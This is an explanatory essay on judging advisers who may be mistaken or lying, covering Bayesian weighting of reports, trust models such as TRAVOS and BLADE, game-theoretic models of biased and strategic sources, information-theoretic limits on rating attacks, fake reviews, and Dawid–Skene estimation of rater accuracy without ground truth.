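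There is a 1 in 36 chance that the first two advisers make the same mistake, and if they do, you may never recover. If you weigh every report, three correct ones are enough to put the true interval ahead. With the rejection rule, you throw out each correct report because the truth looks too unlikely, and any further report for the wrong interval makes you more certain of it. The order of the reports also matters, because you judge each one by those you accepted before it.

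Muller and colleagues prove more generally that if advisers don't collude, you can work out separately what each report implies and then multiply the results, correcting for the prior. Because you interpret each report on its own, you never need to penalize disagreement between reports.

The intuition behind the penalty is partly right, because a lone dissenter is often wrong. In the example, the third adviser has only a 9% chance of being right. But Bayes' rule already accounts for this, which is why the dissenting report lowers your confidence only from 90% to 83%. You can also trust the third adviser less in future, but if you use that lower trust to reweigh the same report, you count the disagreement twice.

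In a simulation of 10,000 decisions about whether to deal with a supplier, agents that penalized disagreement rejected correct advice in 15% to 20% of cases. With ten advisers, this changed their final decision less than 10% of the time. They earned somewhat less than agents that weighed every report, but much more than agents that ignored all advice. Endogenous discounting is therefore often a tolerable mistake for a busy agent, though in an unlucky case the agent's beliefs may become almost impossible to correct.

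The full proof fails if advisers collude, since ten coordinated reports may contain no more information than one. Muller and colleagues show that even then, you shouldn't discount a report for conflicting with your own experience of the supplier. They recommend looking directly for colluding groups. Checking whether a report agrees with the majority is unreliable, because a large enough group of liars becomes the majority. An extreme case, from the HABIT paper, is a supplier so new that nobody has dealt with it, so every adviser who reports experience with it is making it up.

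Checking against outcomes avoids the problem because D can disagree with everyone and still build up a good record if later deliveries prove D right. (Muller and colleagues list TRAVOS among the models that commit the fallacy, while its developers call it exogenous. The developers have the better case, since TRAVOS judges D by what happened after D's earlier opinions. The criticism applies only if some of those earlier deliveries came from B, because the same deliveries would then shape your opinion of B and the weight you give to D's.)

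### What a track record leaves open

**Motive.** BLADE can correct for D's reversed ratings without establishing why they are reversed. Regan and colleagues note that the adviser in their example may be lying, or may care only about the condition of the goods, which might be better when they arrive late. As with A's record, which motive D has matters once the stakes change.

**The supplier's effect on the record.** Suppose D truthfully tells you that B is on time 80% of the time, and B then makes three deliveries to you. There is about a 10% chance that at least two are late, which would make D look wrong. More deliveries make such a misleading sample less likely, but they don't help if B treats its customers differently. For example, B may send its best drivers to you because you are a larger customer. D's complaints would then be accurate about D's deliveries but a poor guide to yours,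 and a model that compares D's reports with your outcomes would lower its estimate of D's reliability as if D had lied.

A test of HABIT on real data shows this in a case where no reports were dishonest. Teacy and colleagues measured the response times of 50 news websites from three computers at the University of Southampton and one in rural Ireland. One Southampton computer then had to predict how fast a site would respond to it. Reports from the other Southampton computers brought its error close to zero, while reports from Ireland generally helped less. The Irish computer had measured its own connection correctly, but its reports were a less reliable guide to response times in Southampton.

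You see how a haulier performs only if you use it. If rater D warns you against a good haulier and you take the advice, you never discover that D was wrong. D's record will therefore include false praise, which leads to a bad delivery, but may miss false warnings. To check D's warnings, you have to ignore some of them, preferably on shipments whose loss would matter little.

TRAVOS and the published versions of HABIT assume that behavior stays the same. Suppose D has been right a hundred times in a row and then starts to lie every time. After ten lies, the beta formula still estimates D's accuracy at 101/112, or about 90%.

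To deal with this, BLADE gradually discounts old evidence by multiplying its old counts by a factor between 0 and 1 after each observation. With a factor of 0.9, D's score falls to about 35% after the same ten lies. But the score then depends on only about ten observations' worth of evidence, however long you have known D, and an honest adviser's score drops from near 100% to 73% after three mistakes in a row. In a simulation where a seller's behavior changed halfway through, Regan and colleagues found that discounting made BLADE recover much faster but made its estimates less stable before the change.

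Forgetting works best against an adviser whose behavior changes and stays changed. It doesn't protect against one who, like Tucker's adversary, builds up trust for a single lie, because it helps only after the lie.

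## What can be learned from a source that may lie strategically

To anticipate a lie from an adviser with a good record, you have to consider what the adviser gains from each report. The adviser also considers how you will react, so the best choice for each of you depends on what the other does. Game theorists look for an *equilibrium* in such situations, a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

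### What a biased source can still tell you

Suppose part of B's shipment arrives damaged. A inspects the shipment and reports to you, and you decide what percentage to deduct from B's bill. You want the deduction to equal the damaged share, but A competes with B and wants it to be five percentage points higher. Before A reports, you consider every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. For both you and A, the loss is the squared difference between the actual deduction and the preferred one.

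You can't take a precise figure from A at face value, because A would add five points to it. If you subtracted five points to make up for this, A would add ten, and so on. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium such a source reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.)

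If the damage is exactly at the boundary x between two intervals, A must not care which of the two you believe. A's ideal deduction there is x + b, where b is A's bias (here 1/20), so x + b must lie halfway between the deductions you would make for the two intervals. Since you deduct the midpoint of whichever interval A reports, each interval must be wider than the one below it by 4b, or 20 percentage points.

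With N intervals, these extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, which must be less than 1. Three intervals use 0.6 of the scale, but four would need 1.2, so at most three are possible. The three share the remaining 0.4 equally, so the first is 2/15 wide and the boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15.

| A's report | Actual damage | Your deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 to 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Moderate | 13.3% to 46.7% | 30% |
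| Heavy | 46.7% to 100% | 73.3% |

The first boundary is at 13.3% damage, where A would like a deduction of 18.3%, halfway between 6.7% and 30%. With any less damage, A prefers to report "light", which is true. A report of light damage goes against A's interests and is also the most precise of the three.

Your typical error (the root mean square) is 13 percentage points, compared with 29 if you ignored A and always deducted half. There could be seven intervals if A's bias were one point, but only two if it were ten. If the bias is 25 points or more, you learn nothing from what A says.

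Three intervals is the maximum. Other equilibria have two intervals or none, and when there are none, you ignore A and A has no reason to be informative. You also need to know A's bias to interpret the report correctly, and in practice you would have to guess it. Still, the model shows why a vague report need not mean that A is ignorant. A knows the damage exactly but can credibly say only "moderate", and pressing A for a number won't make the report more informative.

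### What a good record is worth

Often you don't know whether A is a friend who shares your interests or an enemy who wants you to choose badly. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analyzed how such a source builds trust by providing accurate and valuable information, and when it benefits from exploiting that trust. An enemy may tell the truth for a long time because your trust will make a later lie more effective, but has no reason to wait if it expects no further dealings with you. For example, if one exposed lie would end A's credibility, an enemy who can gain 10 from a lie today and 100 from a lie next month will wait.

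A true report is evidence that a source is a friend only if an enemy might have lied. Suppose you are 90% sure that A is a friend, and A then gives fifty true reports about small shipments. If an enemy would have lied about one in ten of them, the chance of fifty true reports from an enemy is only 0.5%, and you should now be 99.9% sure. If an enemy would have told the truth about all fifty while waiting for a large shipment, you should still be 90% sure. One true report that lost A a contract may be stronger evidence than all fifty, because an enemy would have been tempted to lie.

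An enemy can also lie more without being exposed if friends make honest mistakes. When friends are never wrong, a single false report proves that A is an enemy. But if friends and enemies both see correctly 80% of the time, and enemies always report the opposite of what they saw, a false report is four times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. One false report then lowers your confidence that A is a friend only from 90% to 69%.

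In these models the friend always tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asked whether a friend who can choose what to say would still tell the truth. Suppose an inspector tells you whether B was to blame for a late delivery. You start out thinking there is a 50% chance that B was, and the inspector judges this correctly 80% of the time. You also think there is an even chance that she is good, meaning she wants exactly what you want. Otherwise she is hostile to B and wants you to blame B whatever happened. If good inspectors report what they believe and hostile ones always blame B, your opinion of her changes as follows once you learn whether B was to blame.

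| Her report | The truth | Probability that she is good |
|---|---|---|
| Blames B | B was to blame | 44% |
| Blames B | B was not to blame | 17% |
| Clears B | Either | 100% |

You trust the inspector somewhat less after she correctly accuses B, but you trust her completely after she clears B, even if she was mistaken, because a hostile inspector would never clear B. Morris shows that trust moves in these directions in every equilibrium where her first report carries any information.

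A good inspector therefore has a reason to lie. She cares about her reputation only because she wants you to listen the next time she has something useful to tell you. With these numbers, and if hostile inspectors keep blaming B every time, Morris's formulas imply that she should clear B against her own judgment once the next decision matters to her more than about twelve times as much as this one. But if you expect her to do that, you learn less from her all-clear. If she cares enough about the next decision, you learn nothing from her first report in any equilibrium.

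Keeping track of reputations also has the benefits of making hostile advisers hold back and helping you identify them. Morris finds that either of these benefits, or the loss of honest advice, can be the largest effect, depending on the numbers. A run of favorable reports from someone who fears looking prejudiced may reflect that fear more than B's performance. A source's record may also not reveal its intentions, since Sobel's enemy has a record of true reports and Morris's inspector can have a record of false ones despite meaning well.

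Reports also carry less information when the source wants to look competent. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) found that an expert who wants to seem well informed can credibly convey which way the evidence points but not how strongly, however many different messages are available. You might learn that the expert thinks B was to blame, but not whether that is a hunch or a near certainty.

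### How much liars can hide

So far we have assumed that you know what a dishonest source wants. If you don't, you can prepare for the worst case. In *Information Theoretical Analysis of Unfair Rating Attacks under Subjectivity*, Wang, Muller and colleagues ask how little you can learn from a report when the liars choose their strategy to leave you as ignorant as possible.

Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The truth is one of n equally likely answers. A source is honest with probability p and otherwise a liar. Honest sources are always right, while liars know the truth and can report whatever they like. You know p and the liars' strategy, but not whether this source is a liar.

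Suppose a truck is in one of five bays, and a share p of sources are honest and name the right bay. For a report to be worthless, you must be equally likely to hear "bay 1" wherever the truck is. When the truck is in bay 1, honest sources alone make the probability of hearing "bay 1" at least p, so it must be at least p when the truck is elsewhere. The same is true of the other four bays. The five probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so p can't be more than 1/5. With n possible answers, liars can remove all information only if the honest share is at most 1/n.

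Designers of reputation systems commonly assume that at least half of the participants must be honest. That threshold is right for a yes-or-no question, but with five possible answers you can still learn something when 79% of sources are liars.

When the honest share is above 1/n, the liars do the most harm by always lying and choosing each wrong answer equally often. The information left in a report is then

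log₂ n + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(n − 1)]

With five answers and half the sources lying, this comes to 2.32 − 0.5 − 1.5, or 0.32 bits out of a possible 2.32. Even so, a report raises the probability of the bay it names from 20% to 50%. The table shows how many bits remain in the worst case.

| Possible answers | Without liars | 20% honest | 50% honest | 80% honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
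| 5 | 2.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 1.97 |

It helps to ask questions with many possible answers. "Which bay is the truck in?" is harder to sabotage than "Is it in bay 3?", as long as an honest source could answer both.

When the honest share is below 1/n, always lying is no longer the best way to hide the truth. Wang and colleagues give the example of a game with three cards, an ace, a king and a queen. Alice holds the king and asks Bob what he has. If Bob always lies and says he has the queen, Alice knows he has the ace. Constant lying also gives away information at the depot if only 10% of the sources are honest. The bay a source names is then the least likely place to find the truck, at 10% compared with 22.5% for each of the others. To hide everything, the liars must tell the truth one time in nine, which makes the named bay right 20% of the time, the same as a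 random guess. A true report can therefore be part of a deception even when it isn't meant to build trust.

The best lie also depends on what the liar wants to hide. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems*, consider an adviser who has seen two deliveries by a supplier and tells you how many succeeded. Two-thirds of advisers are honest. To hide what they saw, liars should report the two false numbers equally often. To hide how reliable the supplier is, though, a liar who saw two failures should claim two successes 71% of the time and one success 29%, because one success is closer to the truth and would mislead you less. This reduces what you learn about the supplier from 0.22 bits to 0.19.

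### How honest mistakes help liars

These thresholds assume that honest sources never err, but honest people make mistakes and apply different standards. Wang and colleagues give the example of a clean hotel in a bad neighborhood, which one honest guest praises and another, who cares about location, finds disappointing. They describe honest sources using what amounts to a confusion matrix, with a row for each true answer and a column for each report.

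The argument about the five bays still works with one change. Honest sources now give a particular report most often under one of the possible truths, and that probability is the largest number in the report's column. For the report to be worthless, you must hear it at least p times that often whatever the truth is. Adding up over all reports gives the new threshold:

liars can remove all information if p ≤ 1 / (sum of the column maxima)

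If honest sources are perfect, every column maximum is 1 and the threshold is 1/n again. If they are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the maxima sum to 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and the threshold rises to 1/1.6 = 62.5%. Liars can then destroy all information if they make up 37.5% of sources, compared with 50% when honest sources are perfect.

To verify this, take a large group of sources, 62.5% of them honest, and let the liars always give the wrong answer.

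| Truth | Honest sources who answer yes | Liars who answer yes | Total yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.625 × 0.8 = 50% | 0 | 50% |
| No | 0.625 × 0.2 = 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

You hear yes half the time in both cases, so you learn nothing from the answer. Because honest sources also make mistakes, a smaller share of liars is enough to make the answer uninformative. The next table shows how quickly the required share falls as honest sources make more mistakes.

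| Accuracy of honest sources | Share of liars that destroys all information |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 80% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 60% | 17% |

For a yes-or-no question where honest sources have different rates of misses and false alarms, the sum of the column maxima is 1 plus the hit rate minus the false-positive rate. If honest sources perform like A in the first example, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 8%, the sum is 1.87, and liars can make the reports uninformative if they are 46.5% of the sources. If the reports reach you second-hand through people of the same accuracy, the difference between the two rates shrinks from 0.87 to 0.76, and 43% is enough.

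The effect can be larger when there are more than two possible answers. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, with three possible ratings, the column maxima for honest but opinionated raters are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7. Liars can then hide all the information in the ratings if they make up 44% of the group, instead of the 67% needed against perfect raters.

These results assume that liars know the truth better than honest sources do. If the liars in the yes-or-no example also misperceive 20% of the time and report the opposite of what they believe, some of their lies will be true by accident, and the reports become uninformative when half of all sources are liars. The 37.5% threshold is therefore realistic if the liars are insiders who know exactly what happened, but too pessimistic if everyone looked into the same dark depot.

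Honest error can make a biased source more informative. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) added random communication errors to Crawford and Sobel's model. They found that, with a uniform scale and squared losses, a small amount of error can improve the outcome for almost every size of bias.

In the damaged goods example, suppose A wants the deduction to be 30 points too high. If A's messages always get through without error, you can learn nothing from them. But suppose A can only send you a note, and 2 notes in 27 get lost. In one equilibrium, A sends a note only if more than 10% of the goods are damaged. If a note arrives, you deduct 55%. If none arrives, you deduct 25%, because A may have sent one that got lost. At 10% damage, A would like a deduction of 40%, which is halfway between the two, so A has no reason to cheat. If notes always arrived, you would deduct only 5%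 when you heard nothing, and A would send a note every time.

Your typical error falls only slightly, from 29 points to 27. This improvement is possible because A partly shares your interests and wants a larger deduction when there is more damage. Wang and colleagues' liars want only to keep you ignorant, so they gain nothing from a better way to communicate.

### How trust models cope with the worst lies

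Wang and colleagues tested TRAVOS and BLADE, the models that discount or reinterpret an adviser's ratings, along with a third called MET, which uses an evolutionary algorithm. In the simulations, an adviser reported how many of a supplier's 3 or 10 deliveries had succeeded, and the models estimated how reliable the supplier was. The researchers told TRAVOS and MET the true share of honest advisers, so neither model could fail by misjudging how common liars were. (BLADE doesn't estimate this share.)

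TRAVOS, MET and BLADE all did poorly against the most harmful lies because they were too confident. TRAVOS and MET at first got worse as the share of honest advisers rose, because their confidence in the reports grew faster than the reports improved. That gap closed only when nearly all the advisers were honest. BLADE had earlier succeeded against liars who always reversed the truth, but that success didn't carry over to these liars because they didn't always do so.

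Wang and colleagues assume in their method that liars use the most harmful strategy, then apply Bayes' rule to each report. They ignore reports when honest advisers are too rare for the reports to carry information.

The method's win in the first test proves little, because the method had the liars' exact strategy built in. In a fairer second test, the researchers mixed 90 random strategies with the most harmful one in varying proportions, and the method still came closer to the truth than the other three. But a random strategy usually spreads its lies over many answers, much as the most harmful one does. A liar who always praises the same supplier behaves very differently, and a model that can learn this habit should have an advantage. The method also did better than TRAVOS and MET when it used their estimates of how many advisers were honest.

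These results apply to liars who act separately. *Quantifying robustness of trust systems against collusive unfair rating attacks* extends the measure to liars who coordinate.

### Is it harmful to pretend to be honest?

Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, conclude that what they call a camouflage attack, in which an adviser tells the truth a few times and then lies, is far from the most harmful strategy. Such an adviser is the standard example of a cunning liar and resembles Sobel's enemy.

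In their model, an adviser answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and honest advisers are always right. "Blind" listeners never find out whether an answer was true, while "aware" listeners find out after each one. The table shows how many bits of information five answers give in total, out of a possible five, when half the advisers are liars.

| Liars' strategy | Blind listener | Aware listener |
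|---|---|---|
| Always lie | 0 | 4 |
| Tell the truth twice, then always lie | 2 | 4 |
| Most harmful strategy against this listener | 0 | 1.5 |

A liar gains nothing by pretending to be honest with a blind listener. The listener can't see that the first two answers were true, so it gets two true answers without becoming more trusting.

A listener who knows that an adviser may always lie learns nothing from the first answer, because it is equally likely to be true or false. Once the listener has checked that answer, the adviser's type is clear, and each of the next four answers provides a full bit of information because the listener can reverse a liar's answers. A liar who starts with two true answers only delays the listener's discovery that the adviser is a liar.

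Liars do the most harm to an aware listener by staying unpredictable. Five checked answers can form 32 patterns of true and false. An honest adviser always gives five true answers, so the liars should avoid that pattern and make the other 31 equally likely. Their first answer is then true 48% of the time. More generally, the most harmful liars never tell the truth more than half the time, even at the start.

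A checked record is valuable because liars can make all five answers worthless only by making all 32 patterns equally likely, including the one that honest advisers always produce. They can do this only if at most 1/32 of advisers, or about 3%, are honest. For n answers the threshold is 1/2ⁿ, compared with 1/2 for a listener who never checks. Wang and colleagues found the same threshold in their calculations for two and five answers when the listener's checks are unreliable but better than chance.

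This is a good argument for checking, but a weak reason to stop worrying about camouflage. The calculation assumes that the listener knows the liars' strategy, including when they will stop telling the truth. That listener can rely fully on the first two answers, because everyone is still truthful, and ignores the third. A real listener doesn't know when the lying will start and is likely to trust the third answer more than the first two.

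The measure also counts every question equally. In the table, an aware listener loses one bit out of five to camouflage, and the whole loss falls on the answer where the liar switches. If that answer concerns a shipment worth more than the other four together, the listener loses the information that matters most, despite learning the truth about the other four. Sobel's enemy chooses its moment for this reason. Wang and colleagues show that camouflage does little damage to a listener's knowledge on average, but it may still cause large material losses.

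### Should you block suspected liars?

In theory, blocking a group of raters that you suspect contains many liars can't add information, because an ideal listener could always ignore their reports and so would know no less on average for having them. Wang and colleagues prove that you lose nothing by dropping a group whose reports carry no information, but liars can make the reports uninformative only when the honest share is below the threshold. If you overestimate the number of liars and block a group whose honest share is above the threshold, you lose useful evidence. With five possible answers, a report from a group with 60% liars still raises the probability of the answer it names from 20% to at least 40%, if the honest members are always right and the liars always lie.

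*Fake Reviews* (Glazer, Herrera and Perry, 2020) comes to a similar conclusion about review websites, where filtering may change what fake reviewers write. In their model, honest reviewers give a score between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for good products. Fake reviewers want to convince you that the product is good, whatever its quality.

In one of their examples, a quarter of reviewers are fake and you initially give the product a 50% chance of being good. Without fakes, a perfect score would make you certain that the product is good. The fakes post only scores above 2/3, and they post higher scores more often, in proportions that make every score above 2/3 imply the same 67% probability that the product is good. If one of these scores were more convincing than the others, more fakes would use it until it wasn't. Scores below 2/3 are as informative as they would be without fakes, because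 only honest reviewers give them.

Glazer and colleagues prove that readers do best when the website shows every review unchanged. If the website deleted extreme scores or merged them with others, fake reviewers would adapt in a way that makes honest reviews less informative.

The practical case for blocking starts with information this model leaves out. The website in the model has only the score, while a real one may also have records of whether the reviewer bought the product or has posted from the same address under ten names. A filter that uses this exogenous evidence about the source doesn't penalize a review for its content. Glazer and colleagues report that Yelp filters out 16% of restaurant reviews. They also cite research on hotels which found that fake reviews are much more common on websites where anyone can post than on those where only customers can. A rule that only customers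 may post probably reduces the number of fakes. The theorem holds the share of fakes fixed, but in the model readers learn more when a larger share of reviewers is honest.

Real readers are also far from ideal. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time, two others do no better than coin tosses, and you go with the majority. You will be right only 70% of the time, compared with 90% if you block the two bad sources. An ideal reader would already give those two no weight and so gain nothing from blocking them, but most people don't calculate weights, and a simple average of star ratings counts every rating equally. Even the trust models were overconfident when they had the correct share of honest advisers.

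Blocking a source is therefore a reasonable substitute for weights you can't calculate, especially when reports take a lot of effort to read or the evidence against the source has nothing to do with its opinions. The main drawback is that once you block a source, you can no longer find out whether you misjudged it. You can avoid much of this problem by recording a suspect's reports and checking them against later deliveries, without using them in your decisions. If the suspect turns out to be right or wrong more often than chance, you can start using the reports again.

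## Combining many sources when the right answer is never revealed

Suppose three clerks at the depot, P, Q and R, each note whether the seal on every arriving container is intact. A worker then cuts the seal off and throws it away, so you will never learn who was right about any container. If the clerks' errors are independent, you can still work out how accurate each clerk is.

### Accuracy from agreement

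Say P is right 90% of the time, Q 80% and R 70%, whatever the state of the seal. Two clerks agree when both are right or both are wrong, so P and Q agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of containers. P and R agree on 66% and Q and R on 62%, and these three rates are all you see.

If P and Q have accuracies p and q, and agree at a rate of a, then

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Each factor is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for a randomizing one and −1 for one that is always wrong. The three agreement rates give products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If you multiply the two that involve P and divide by the one that doesn't, Q and R cancel out:

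(2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2p − 1 is 0.8 and P's accuracy is 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for Q and 0.4 for R, which correspond to accuracies of 80% and 70%.

Two clerks would not be enough to work out how accurate each one is. A perfect clerk and one who is right 74% of the time agree on 74% of containers, but so do two clerks who are each right about 85% of the time. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* makes the same point about doctors and argues for using three observers. Adding a third clerk, R, doesn't help if R is guessing, because R then agrees with each of the others half the time and the formula for P becomes 0/0.

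You also need a lot of containers. With 100, each agreement rate is typically off by 4 or 5 percentage points. If the rates happened to come out at 78%, 70% and 58%, the formula would give P an accuracy of 109%.

There is also a second solution, which a larger sample can't rule out, because 0.64 has two square roots. If 2p − 1 is −0.8, then P is right 10% of the time, Q 20% and R 30%. These clerks would agree with one another exactly as often as the first three, because reversing everyone's answers doesn't change who agrees with whom. To choose between the two solutions, you have to assume that most sources beat chance or have at least a little information that didn't come from the clerks. For example, if you had seen two of the seals yourself and P was right about both, that would favor the first solution by 81 to 1.

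The accuracies also determine how strong the evidence from a vote is. When all three clerks say that a seal was broken, the likelihood ratio is 9 × 4 × 7/3, or 84. When Q and R say so and P disagrees, the ratio is only 1.04, so the majority is hardly better than a coin toss.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Sources are rarely equally accurate on every kind of case. A clerk may be good at spotting broken seals but often mistake intact ones for broken. A question may also have more than two possible answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed both complications. They studied medical records in which several doctors classify the same patient and nobody knows the right classification, and looked for the error rates that would make the doctors' actual reports most probable.

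The algorithm guesses the answers, uses them to grade the sources, uses the grades to improve the answers, and repeats. It keeps track of three quantities:

- T(i, k) is the current probability that the truth about case i is k.
- π(k) is the share of all cases where the truth is k.
- θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that source j reports l when the truth is k. For each source, these numbers form a confusion matrix.

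A common starting point is to set T(i, k) to the share of sources that reported k for case i. The first step then grades the sources as if these probabilities were correct:

θⱼ(k, l) = [sum of T(i, k) over the cases where j reported l] / [sum of T(i, k) over all the cases j reported on]

π(k) = average of T(i, k) over all cases

The second step is Bayes' rule. Write yᵢⱼ for source j's report on case i:

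T(i, k) = π(k) × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ π(m) × Πⱼ θⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ)

The calculation multiplies the probabilities of all the sources' reports, which is correct only if the sources make errors independently. You repeat the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

This happens with the three clerks if half the seals are broken, the number of containers is unlimited, and the first guess is whatever the majority said.

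| Round | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 72% |
| 5 | 88% | 81% | 70% |
| 15 | 90% | 80% | 70% |

The majority vote overrates Q and R because each of them helps to form the majority that grades them. It underrates P, who loses a mark for being right when the other two are wrong. The later rounds correct this, but Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". It is sure in the sense that no round makes the observed reports less probable, but it can settle on a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall. Starting from the majority vote usually keeps it away from the reversed solution, which relies on the assumption that most sources beat chance.

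The original data came from five anaesthetists who used standard patient forms to rate 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the other four rated them once. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) fits a Bayesian version of the model to these data and estimates that 37% of the patients belonged in category 1, 41% in category 2, 14% in category 3 and 7% in category 4. When a patient belonged in category 1, the first anaesthetist said so 86% of the time and chose category 2 10% of the time. All the anaesthetists were fairly accurate, and most of their wrong ratings were off by one point.

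The model gave one category a probability close to 1 for 40 of the 45 patients. The hardest case was patient 3, with a 61% chance of category 2 and a 39% chance of category 1, an uncertainty that a simple majority vote would not have shown.

I think these figures are a little less reliable than the model implies. It treats the first anaesthetist's three ratings as three independent opinions out of seven, but a doctor who misreads a form once may well misread it the same way a month later. All five doctors also worked from the same forms, so if a form left out a heart condition, they could all agree on the wrong category and the model would treat it as correct.

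Pullin and colleagues' software starts from a weak belief that raters are right 60% of the time, which is given the same weight as eight past ratings. This is another form of the assumption that raters beat chance. Pullin and colleagues also describe later versions of the model. In one, the estimate for a rater with few ratings moves toward the group's average, which generally improved predictions in simulations and examples. Another would allow for the difficulty of each case, so that raters could all do badly on a hard one without breaking the independence assumption, but it has so many unknowns that it is difficult to fit to small datasets.

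The same model works when people judge which of two answers from a language model is more truthful, since there is often no answer key for that either. It can also be used to grade language models that act as judges, but they are more likely than people to make the same errors as each other.

### What a confusion matrix shows

A single accuracy figure hides the kind of mistake a source makes. These sources report on whether B's seals were broken.

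| Source | Says "broken" when it was | Says "broken" when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | 5% |
| Quick to see damage | 95% | 40% |
| Reluctant to report damage | 24% | 2% |
| Randomizing | 30% | 30% |
| Reversed | 5% | 95% |

As in BLADE, a randomizing source's reports don't affect the result, because the rows of its matrix are identical, and the reversed source is as useful as the accurate one. On a four-point scale, a rater who thinks that 1 means "worst" when it means "best" has large numbers in the two corners of the matrix where 1 becomes 4 and 4 becomes 1. The algorithm would interpret those ratings correctly even if nobody noticed the misunderstanding.

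Pullin and colleagues show a one-sided bias in a second dataset, where five dentists looked for decay in X-rays of several thousand teeth. Four were very good at recognizing healthy teeth but missed a lot of decay. The fifth was much better at recognizing decay than healthy teeth. All five dentists saw nothing wrong with 1,880 teeth, and only the fifth reported decay in another 789.

The matrix doesn't show why the fifth dentist disagrees with the other four. The fifth dentist may be cautious, use a stricter definition of decay, or earn money from fillings. The fifth dentist may also be right. If the other four all tend to miss early decay, many of those 789 teeth were decayed, and the model's estimate of the truth repeats their shared error.

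*FUSE-BEE*, by Şensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, corrects for sources that reverse the truth, but like BLADE, it does so without establishing whether a source is lying or incompetent. In the paper's example, a decision maker asks whether a highway is blocked. John knows that it is, with evidence equivalent to 198 observations for and 4 against, but reports 3 for and 197 against. Alice knows nothing and makes up a confident answer. The method reverses John's report and replaces Alice's with complete uncertainty.

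Their method avoids the problem of the two solutions by comparing each source with the listener's own opinions on some of the same questions, so it works only as well as those opinions. On a new question, the method also assumes that sources with similar answers are behaving the same way, and judges them as a group. This saves a great deal of computing, since 20 sources with three possible behaviors each allow about 3.5 billion combinations. But it also means that liars who agree can make one another look reliable if the listener hasn't already learned to distrust them.

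### When sources share their errors

Suppose three language models answer yes-or-no questions, and all three learned the same misconceptions from the same training text. On 10% of questions, they all give the same wrong answer. On the other 90%, each is right eight times in nine, independently of the others, so each model is right 80% of the time overall.

Any two of the three models agree on 82% of questions, so the agreement formula puts each model's accuracy at 90%. This estimate is too high because it counts nearly all the shared errors as correct answers. A majority vote among the three is right 87% of the time, and adding more models of the same kind cannot raise this above 90%.

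Copying is worse, because three copies of one liar always agree, so each product in the formula is 1 and each copy appears infallible. Having good sources as well may not help. Suppose two more clerks join P, Q and R, but they only copy what R wrote.

| Source | True accuracy | Estimate from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 66% |
| Q | 80% | 62% |
| R and the two copies | 70% | 100% |

R now controls three votes out of five, so the first guess at the answers is R's list. R and the copies match that list perfectly, so they score 100%, and no later round can change that. The algorithm scores P and Q by how often they agree with R. If R were a liar who always reported the opposite of the truth, the algorithm would still rate R at 100%, and would rate the honest clerks P and Q at only 10% and 20%.

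Partial copying does a lot of damage too. In the first example, A reported that B had failed to deliver, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 8%, which raised the probability of failure from 10% to 57%. Now a second witness of the same quality says the same thing, but there is a chance c that this witness merely repeated A. Given that A has reported a failure, the second report has a likelihood ratio of

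[c + (1 − c) × 0.95] / [c + (1 − c) × 0.08]

| Chance of copying | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Probability that B failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9 | 94% |
| 10% | 5.6 | 88% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 70% |
| 100% | 1 | 57% |

A one-in-ten chance of copying cuts the likelihood ratio by more than half, because an independent witness would rarely repeat A's mistake, while one who copies A always would.

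### How to detect it

With only three sources and a yes-or-no question, you can't test for dependence from the reports alone. There are eight possible patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: a hit rate and a false-positive rate for each source, and the share of cases where the answer is yes. It can therefore usually fit the data perfectly whether or not its assumptions are true.

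A fourth source changes this, because there are now fifteen numbers and nine unknowns. Suppose S copies R. Calculating P's accuracy from P, Q and R gives 90%, but calculating it from P, R and S gives 66%. If the errors were independent, the two results would differ only by chance, so some of the sources' errors must be related, though you can't always tell which sources from the reports. If all the sources share their errors equally, as the language models did, every set of three gives the same 90%, and you can't detect the shared errors this way.

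Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Say two clerks record which of ten bays each truck used, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If they work independently, they are both right 64% of the time, compared with 80% if one copies the other, so a shared correct answer favors copying by only 1.25 to 1. Two independent clerks give the same wrong answer 0.44% of the time, compared with 20% if one copies, so a single shared mistake favors copying by 45 to 1. To tell which shared answers are mistakes, you need to know the correct bay for a few trucks.

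Clerks who both misread a smudged sign, or who agreed to lie, would give matching reports, just as if one had copied the other. Telling these explanations apart requires finding out how each clerk got the answer, for example by sending them to look at different times or keeping them from talking beforehand. Colluders can also defeat the statistical tests by disagreeing about trucks that don't matter to them.

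### Counting the same testimony twice

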